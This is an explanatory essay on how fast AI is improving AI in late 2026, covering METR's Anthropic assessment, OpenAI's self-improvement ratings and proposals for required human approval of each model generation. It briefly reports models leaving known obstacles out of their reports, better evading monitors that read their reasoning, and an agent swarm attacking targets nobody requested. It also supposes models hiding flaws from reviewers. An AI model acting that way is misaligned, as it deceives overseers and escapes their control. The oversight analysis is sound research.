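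The extra computing power could instead be used to create more inhabitants. Each would be as intelligent as before, but the society as a whole might invent things faster. Hutter allows that a very large society might count as a more intelligent being, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no reason to assume that this continues without limit.

At first, people outside would see the software minds working faster. They could record what happened and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Eventually they might not be able to tell the activity from noise, since perfectly compressed information looks random to anyone who can't decode it. Hutter doubts they would still connect what they saw with intelligence. So it is possible that nobody, inside or outside, would observe an intelligence explosion.

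Machines that did AI research would be in a different position, because their experiments would not speed up with them. An AI researcher running a thousand times faster would experience a three-month training run as a wait of 250 years. Hutter also considers an agent that becomes faster while its surroundings stay the same. It has more time to think about each observation, and should make better decisions. But new information seems to it to arrive more slowly, and there may be a limit to how much it can learn by thinking longer about the same information.

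Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses it does, because extra intelligence can't help a player who never makes a mistake. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but no practical computer could work it out. To measure intelligence in general, Hutter uses a formal definition he developed with Shane Legg, which scores every agent between 0 and 1 for how well it achieves goals across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it.

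On such a scale, a machine can improve forever and gain very little. Changing the scale can make the same progress look like an explosion. If I is the original score and the new score is 1/(1 − I), then 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the new score goes to infinity as I approaches 1. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a machine that scores 0.999 hardly seems a hundred times as intelligent as one that scores 0.9. But he adds that a tiny advantage may decide who wins, as a fraction of a second does in a race.

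Like Chalmers, Hutter doubts that people are close to the top of that scale, though he can't rule it out. He finds it plausible that machines could become much more intelligent than people, but leaves open whether the result should be called an explosion.

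## Who does the work of improving AI in late 2026

People still ran AI research in autumn 2026, but AI had probably made it a good deal faster. The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data to find out whether the company's progress had sped up and how much of any speedup was due to AI.

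They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, mainly by assisting researchers. AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, and figures for the computing power it used in different kinds of training. They also saw staff numbers, counts of code, spending on AI agents, surveys of employees, and documents about agents' autonomous research. They interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers who knew the subject especially well met METR's staff often, collected data and gave feedback. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

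Most of the important evidence is still secret. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the removed material, and those conclusions did depend on it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

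Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worries about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

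Since outsiders can't check most of the evidence, it matters whether METR had a motive for finding an acceleration. Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it access to their models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Rapid progress might attract investors, but a report about AI escaping human control might not, so it is hard to say which result would have suited the company.

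METR's staff also hadn't expected a marked acceleration, because they thought returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi's commentary on the assessment, adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company has made about two years' progress, at the earlier rate, in one.

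The trend is less clear from released models alone. thezvi concedes that someone looking only at those could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at the old rate. A jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting acceleration until there are enough later models. METR had scores for three unreleased models, which it calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October. The recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

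The confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies.

One possible reason for the lower figure is that Anthropic was catching up. It used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's original index, and by November the two companies' best models were about level. In his commentary on OpenAI's newest models, thezvi allows that some of the change in Anthropic's trend might come from this and from a shift in the company's focus. METR similarly says that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic only sped up from a slow start to a normal pace, its acceleration doesn't show that AI developers in general are getting faster.

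Most tasks in the index also have answers that software can check. Progress may have been slower on work that is hard to define or grade, including a lot of research. But METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated improvements in real use.

METR's staff disagreed about how to combine this evidence. Most of those who worked on the project settled on a rate of progress about twice the old one, but they wouldn't be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval and is probably the better guide. It runs from a modest speedup in AI research to Anthropic making three years' progress, at the old rate, every year.

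### Separating AI from computing power

Models can improve because a company trains them with more computing power or because it finds better methods. Anthropic was using more computing power all along, but steady growth in computing power would have produced steady growth in the scores, so that growth would have had to speed up to explain the acceleration. METR had figures for training in each area and is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

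That leaves better methods, which may come from more staff, more experiments, help from AI, or a period when good ideas happened to be easier to find. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) mentions one of them, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Reinforcement learning let companies make more progress with the same effort.

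By October 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lorica reports that METR's tentative figure is about 80 per cent. This estimate is harder to assess than the change in the scores because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that 80 per cent is too high. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but researchers also need computing power to test ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

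software progress = labour^0.55 × experiments^0.45

Suppose labour and experiments both double. Progress then doubles too, and going by the exponents, 55 per cent of the gain comes from labour and 45 per cent from computing power. If AI did all the extra labour, and other causes account for the fifth of the acceleration that METR guesses, AI's share is 0.8 × 0.55, or 44 per cent. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

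It is also reasonable to credit AI with the extra experiments, since the company wouldn't have paid for them if its researchers hadn't become faster. That way of counting is better for estimating what would happen if AI stopped helping, whereas counting the experiments separately is better for estimating what would happen if a government limited the computing power for them, the policy Tadepalli favours.

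### How close is the crossover?

These figures allow a rough check of Bostrom's crossover, after which most of the improvement comes from the system's own work. Let the pace before October 2025 be 1. If it is now 2, and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, AI accounts for 0.8 of the present 2, or 40 per cent. The result for other assumptions is:

| Present pace, compared with before October 2025 | AI caused 80% of the increase | AI caused 50% of the increase |
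|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 18% | 12% |
| 2 times | 40% | 25% |
| 3 times | 53% | 33% |

Anthropic is past the crossover only under the combination most favourable to AI. The percentages are slightly too low because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025.

They also measure only what would be lost without AI. If AI stopped helping, the pace in the central case would fall from 2 to 1.2, a loss of 40 per cent. If people stopped working, it would presumably fall by far more than 60 per cent, because AI can't yet make the most important contributions alone. The two shares would then add up to more than 100 per cent. Bostrom's equation adds the efforts of people and machines, but in a laboratory where each depends on the other, there may be no single correct way to divide the credit.

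By the same arithmetic, METR's assessment is consistent with Anthropic's own account. Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, Benzinga (2026) reported. METR compares the current pace with that of an earlier period. In the central case, research proceeds at 2 times the earlier pace with AI and would proceed at 1.2 times that pace without it, so the speed-up from AI is about 1.7. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment.

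Anthropic said in August that it had become less confident in its judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models did too well on them for the tests to register further improvement. METR's work on public models has also run into difficulties, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. The tests are failing at a time when a model's contribution to AI R&D is large enough to matter.

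### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the full version.

Suppose half of all progress normally comes from training with more computing power and half from better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for two to three times.

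Better methods require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the gain, or four to nine times. After adjusting for easy ideas running out sooner when research goes faster, she guesses that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, though she says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

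Anthropic's employees give a similar figure. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

The agreement isn't strong confirmation. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the wording and the well-known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. An informal poll has most of the same faults. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

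Tadepalli's point also means that researchers would need a smaller speed-up. If experiments tripled along with labour, researchers would only have to work three times as fast for methods to improve three times as fast, because √(3 × 3) = 3. The published evidence doesn't show whether researchers' speed-up is three or ten.

Cotra asks readers to picture each researcher as someone who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than as a team of ten. In this picture, AI supplies nine days' worth of the researcher's output, but the researcher still directs all ten. The parity argument doesn't allow for this kind of partnership, in which the machines add a great deal but can't replace the people they work with.

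Whether people keep that role depends partly on how long the speed-up keeps growing. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and says it isn't confident in its current view.

Davidson now expects AI to take over all of AI research sooner than he used to. His view of what would happen afterwards has changed less. Progress has roughly doubled without running into a limit on experiments, and he thinks this rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks. A limit could still appear later, for example if many of the best methods work only in larger and larger training runs.

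### Anthropic's and OpenAI's own measures

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share was under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. People still supervise the work counted in this figure.

Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. A model may misjudge how much a piece of research depended on Claude, and people can't easily tell whether it makes the same mistake every month. The index also doesn't measure how important the work was. If Claude led about a quarter of the projects but people led all the ones that changed the next model, both the 26 per cent figure and METR's more cautious account would be correct.

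thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, who extends the trend and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts are sensitive to the shape of the curve. A standard S-curve that starts at 1 per cent in February and passes through 26 per cent in August reaches 50 per cent in October 2026 and 90 per cent the following February. Anthropic told METR in that same autumn that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. Either the share has grown more slowly than this curve, or leading a project under supervision is a much smaller achievement than it sounds.

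The evidence is strongest for programming. Anthropic describes engineers who direct Claude and review its code instead of writing code themselves. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of the hardest and least specified coding tasks that month, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In another of Anthropic's tests, each new model tries to make a training program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The result depends on how slow the original program was, and code that experts have already improved offers smaller gains, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic can now train its models 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures and that Anthropic published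 them days after filing to go public.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI hopes to have a fully fledged automated researcher by March 2028.

A person still had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. That makes "intern" a fair description, since interns also need help with tasks of that length. But the percentage doesn't show how much help each task needed, so it can't show how much time the system saved. The records of OpenAI's shorter tasks, on which Ramez Naam bases his doubts, can't show that either.

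### OpenAI's High rating for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024.

Critical means that AI research is fully automated. A model could reach this level by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example was the step from its o1 model to o3, which would then take about four weeks. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling, is well short of fivefold, though the two companies measure progress differently.

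OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. Astra was the first model with a High rating in this category that OpenAI released to the public. The card's wording does not rule out that an unreleased model had reached High earlier.

thezvi describes the five tests behind the assessment. In the first, a model gets the code and logs of failed experiments at OpenAI and has to find out what went wrong. In the second, it writes a small program that performs a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip. The third asks it to reduce the time needed to train NanoGPT, the small language model that METR also used. In the fourth, it gives an existing model further training to make it better at a particular task, within a fixed budget. In the last, it builds prediction models from competition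 data, and OpenAI ranks the results against reference solutions.

thezvi singles out the NanoGPT result as a huge jump. It is notable because the task resembles a real part of AI research, and because METR's earlier agent had soon run out of improvements on a similar one. But OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index shows only a very small gap between Astra and Sol. It also has too few data points to establish whether Astra is above the company's trend. thezvi doesn't think the five tests are enough for a full picture, although he finds them adequate alongside the company's experience of using the model internally.

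In each of the five tests, someone had already chosen the problem and defined success. That suits the High level, which describes an assistant engineer. An engineer who can speed up a training program is very useful even if she never decides what to train. But because Astra didn't have to choose the problems or define success, a perfect score on all five tests wouldn't show that it could run a research programme.

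Other results in the system card suggest that people can't yet leave the checking to these models. Both Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. A researcher who receives a summary of forty overnight experiments needs to know about the ones that went wrong, so an assistant that leaves them out wastes her time even when its code is excellent. The new Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

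### Research without a prepared problem

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave agents a harder kind of task. They used two research questions from papers that had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

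Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail at research. The judges may also have been strict, because they had spent months on the same problems and had their own views about how to solve them. But few people were better placed to notice a result that only looked convincing. The failures fit the rest of the evidence, since the agents managed the engineering but fell short on the research as a whole.

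Both models were also older and weaker than the ones Anthropic and OpenAI were using by October. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies have better models than the public and use far more computing power on them. An experiment by outsiders may therefore be out of date by the time it is published, and may underestimate what a company could do with the same model and a larger budget.

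Agents have had more success when people set up the work for them. In August 2026, with this preparation, automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures, in which models behave in ways their developers don't intend. Like OpenAI's tests, this suggests that much of the remaining human work comes before the agents start.

### Who does what

The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that the division of labour between people and AI varies by stage. It covers two companies over a few months, and some of it comes only from the companies themselves. People and AI also share the work within most stages. An engineer who reviews Claude's code is still taking part in the programming, and a researcher who picks an experiment may be choosing from a list that Claude wrote.

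| Stage of research | Who does it in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | People | OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. Its tests for the High level all start from problems that people chose. |
| Having ideas | Mainly people, with AI's help | METR found that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. |
| Writing code | Mainly AI, while people direct and review | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May. This is the company's own figure. |
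| Running experiments | AI and people together | OpenAI's system does well-defined tasks, but over half of its successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human help. |
| Judging results | Mainly people | The original authors rejected both results in the study by Kirgis and co-authors. OpenAI's new models more often left known obstacles out of their reports. |
| Deciding on training runs | People | Axios reported in August that people at AI laboratories still set the goals and oversaw the computing infrastructure. |

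## Whether people should keep a required place in improving AI

In late 2026, people still decide when to train the next model, partly because AI can't yet do the whole job of building one. Once it can, a company might keep people in the process only if a rule required it. Such a rule would slow research. Opponents consider this its main drawback, but some supporters want the rule largely for that reason.

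### Checking each generation before it builds the next

The best argument for a rule is that a model that helps to train its successor may pass on a flaw that nobody has noticed. Suppose each generation has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious flaw that all later generations inherit. The chance of at least one such flaw in ten generations is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If people examine every model before it builds the next and catch four flaws in five, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the lower one holds only if the checks keep working. If models get better at hiding flaws, later checks will catch fewer of them.

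Scientists proposed a rule of this kind in Beijing in March 2024, at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists among them Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that an AI must not be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so a model couldn't get around it by building a better successor.

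The statement's wording is stricter than it may look. It concerns what a system is *able* to do, so a model that could improve itself alone might already violate it, even if the model waited for permission. Because the statement requires human assistance as well as approval, people would have to do some of the work, though it doesn't specify how much. It also puts the burden of proof on developers and calls on governments to register large training runs.

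On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a more modest request, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Willison, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would be for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone could therefore sign without wanting a slowdown yet. OpenAI endorsed the letter, saying it expected that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

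By September, Amodei wanted the slowdown itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in the July attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

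Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that current models are much more informative, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

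None of these steps requires a person to approve each new model. The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", while still calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. Machines working alone could obey a speed limit, and a rule requiring human approval would allow AI to improve at almost any speed if the person signed quickly.

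But an approval rule with a minimum review time also limits how quickly one generation of AI can follow another. If people must have two weeks to examine each generation, there can't be more than 26 generations in a year. Growth could still be very fast, but the time per generation couldn't shrink towards zero, so there could be no singularity in the strict mathematical sense, however clever the machines became.

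### The case against making AI wait

A required review period would slow AI development proportionally more as machines get faster, which is the situation the rule's supporters have in mind. If a generation takes twelve weeks to build, a two-week review makes the cycle about 17 per cent longer. If machines could build a generation in one week, the same review would make the cycle three times as long.

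People would then wait longer for any benefits of better AI. Amodei raises this objection to his own proposal. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a short delay would lead to many preventable deaths, so it would be justified only if it made a disaster sufficiently less likely.

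The best-known opponents of a slowdown in 2026 cited competition. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and then said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes both men. Trump also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The column answers that they may expect to control the regulation, which the economist George Stigler argued industries usually do.

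China objected too, for nearly the opposite reason. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Beijing called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei does want to restrict China's access to advanced chips during a slowdown, but it is about the proposal's terms and doesn't rule out human control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping calling that year for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and has collected the most encouraging remarks, which don't commit China to anything.

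Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known problem in game theory. Each side might prefer that everyone slow down, but would do worst if it slowed down alone. Suppose that breaking a joint slowdown would gain a country G, but would also add a probability p of a catastrophe that costs it L. A country that considers only its own interests will keep to the agreement if

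p × L > G

If L is 100 and G is 10, an added risk of just over 10 per cent is enough to keep the country in the agreement, but if G is 80, the added risk has to be above 80 per cent. Anyone who thinks that winning at AI is all that matters has set G very high, so they will hardly ever find a slowdown worthwhile.

The New Indian Express describes a fuller model of such a race, from researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI. In one of its cases, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to catch up. According to the column, Amodei's plan is an example of this case. In the model, the case ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not when its chips are cut off. That suggests telling China a good deal about accidents like the Hugging Face attack, though a model with only two players and four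 parameters is a weak basis for foreign policy.

Some academics saw no emergency. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't really see the cause for concern." He thought the growing amount of code written by AI showed only that the technology was helpful. He was responding to Anthropic's own claims, before METR found that the company's progress had about doubled. The doubling makes it harder to say that nothing has changed, but it doesn't show that people are about to lose control.

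Enforcement is a more practical worry. The nuclear powers that signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gave up tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, just like one answering users' questions. Satellites can't measure a rate of self-improvement the way they can count missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a passage in which Anthropic accepts that a real slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree.

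Evaluators working inside an AI company could see much more than a satellite can. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit them, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has provided the full employee-like access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. With good access, an evaluator could fairly easily check whether a company had followed an approval rule, by finding out who approved a model, when, and on what evidence. Finding out whether that person had understood the evidence would be much harder.

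### What Anthropic's own policy requires

Anthropic has set a threshold for the acceleration of its research, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. As 80,000 Hours describes them, these precautions neither require the company to stop its research nor give any particular person a veto over the next model. OpenAI's Critical level, a fivefold acceleration, is much further off.

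Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered February to July, that its models had not reached the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", though a blogger detected "noticeably less conviction" than before in a commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In November, METR reviewed the report and found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra went a little further after reading METR's separate assessment of the company's acceleration, writing in a post quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appeared to have "already" passed the threshold.

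The disagreement may be partly about whether to count all of the acceleration or only AI's contribution to it. METR's central estimates imply that in October Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, but only about 1.7 times as fast as it would have without AI. That would put the company over the threshold by the first measure and just short of it by the second. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times also allows either answer.

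METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In February the company rated the risk from automated research as very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. Two disputes in a year suggest that a company shouldn't be the only judge of its own threshold. Outside review was also slow. The November review came four months after July, and at twice the old pace, four months brings eight months' worth of progress. A rule that took effect only after both sides agreed on a measurement could easily come too late.

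### When machines write more than people can read

A person can approve something without reading it. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from an ordinary software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are code changes that a developer submits for approval before they are added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

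| | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, output per developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

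These figures imply that people reviewed more pull requests than before, but a smaller share of them. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment, and the records don't show whether those reviewers read the changes carefully or at all.

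He and colleagues found no sudden loss of quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair. But these measures would miss faults that nobody had discovered. The company also gave its developers unlimited AI tools and had a lot of new code, where AI helped most, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less strain on reviewers.

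The study doesn't show how people review AI research. Engineers can remove a bad feature from a customer-service program the next day, but a flaw in a model may already have affected its successor by the time they find it. An AI laboratory therefore has more reason to review carefully, and it perhaps has more money to spend on review. But each of its reviewers will still have much more code to check when machines multiply the amount of code and the number of reviewers hardly grows.

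*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers human review of code changes in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor. For a group labelled "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Their work was therefore already getting less review than other people's before AI agents were in use. The evidence for a decline is suggestive, and it comes from public projects rather than the private code behind the leading models.

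People at Anthropic can review only a tiny part of what its AI agents do. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, about 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's main internal platform in August, and Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. Automatic monitors blocked about one decision in 47,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. Reviewing a billion decisions in a month, at ten seconds each, would take more than 17,000 full-time staff.

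Reading a random sample of changes takes less work than reading them all, but it works only for common faults. If 1 per cent of changes share a fault, a reviewer who reads 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. But a machine trying to get a harmful change past her would need only one, and if that is one change in 100,000, she has a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it.

Reviewers can ask AI where to look. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found that 79 per cent used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 25 per cent used it to decide which changes deserved attention. It found no sign that AI review removes the problem of review volume. Relying on AI in this way also means that people use one machine's judgement to check another's, which is a poor safeguard if both miss the same errors.

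Approving each new generation of AI is easier than approving every line of code. A laboratory trains a major new model only a few times a year, so a committee could spend weeks on each decision, run tests that people designed, and refuse permission if the results were unclear. Its members wouldn't need to read all the code, just as a drug regulator doesn't watch every experiment. They would need time, evidence that didn't come only from the system under review, and the authority to refuse. If they had one afternoon and a summary written by the model that would build its own successor, they would meet the legal requirement for human approval, but the model would in effect have made the decision.
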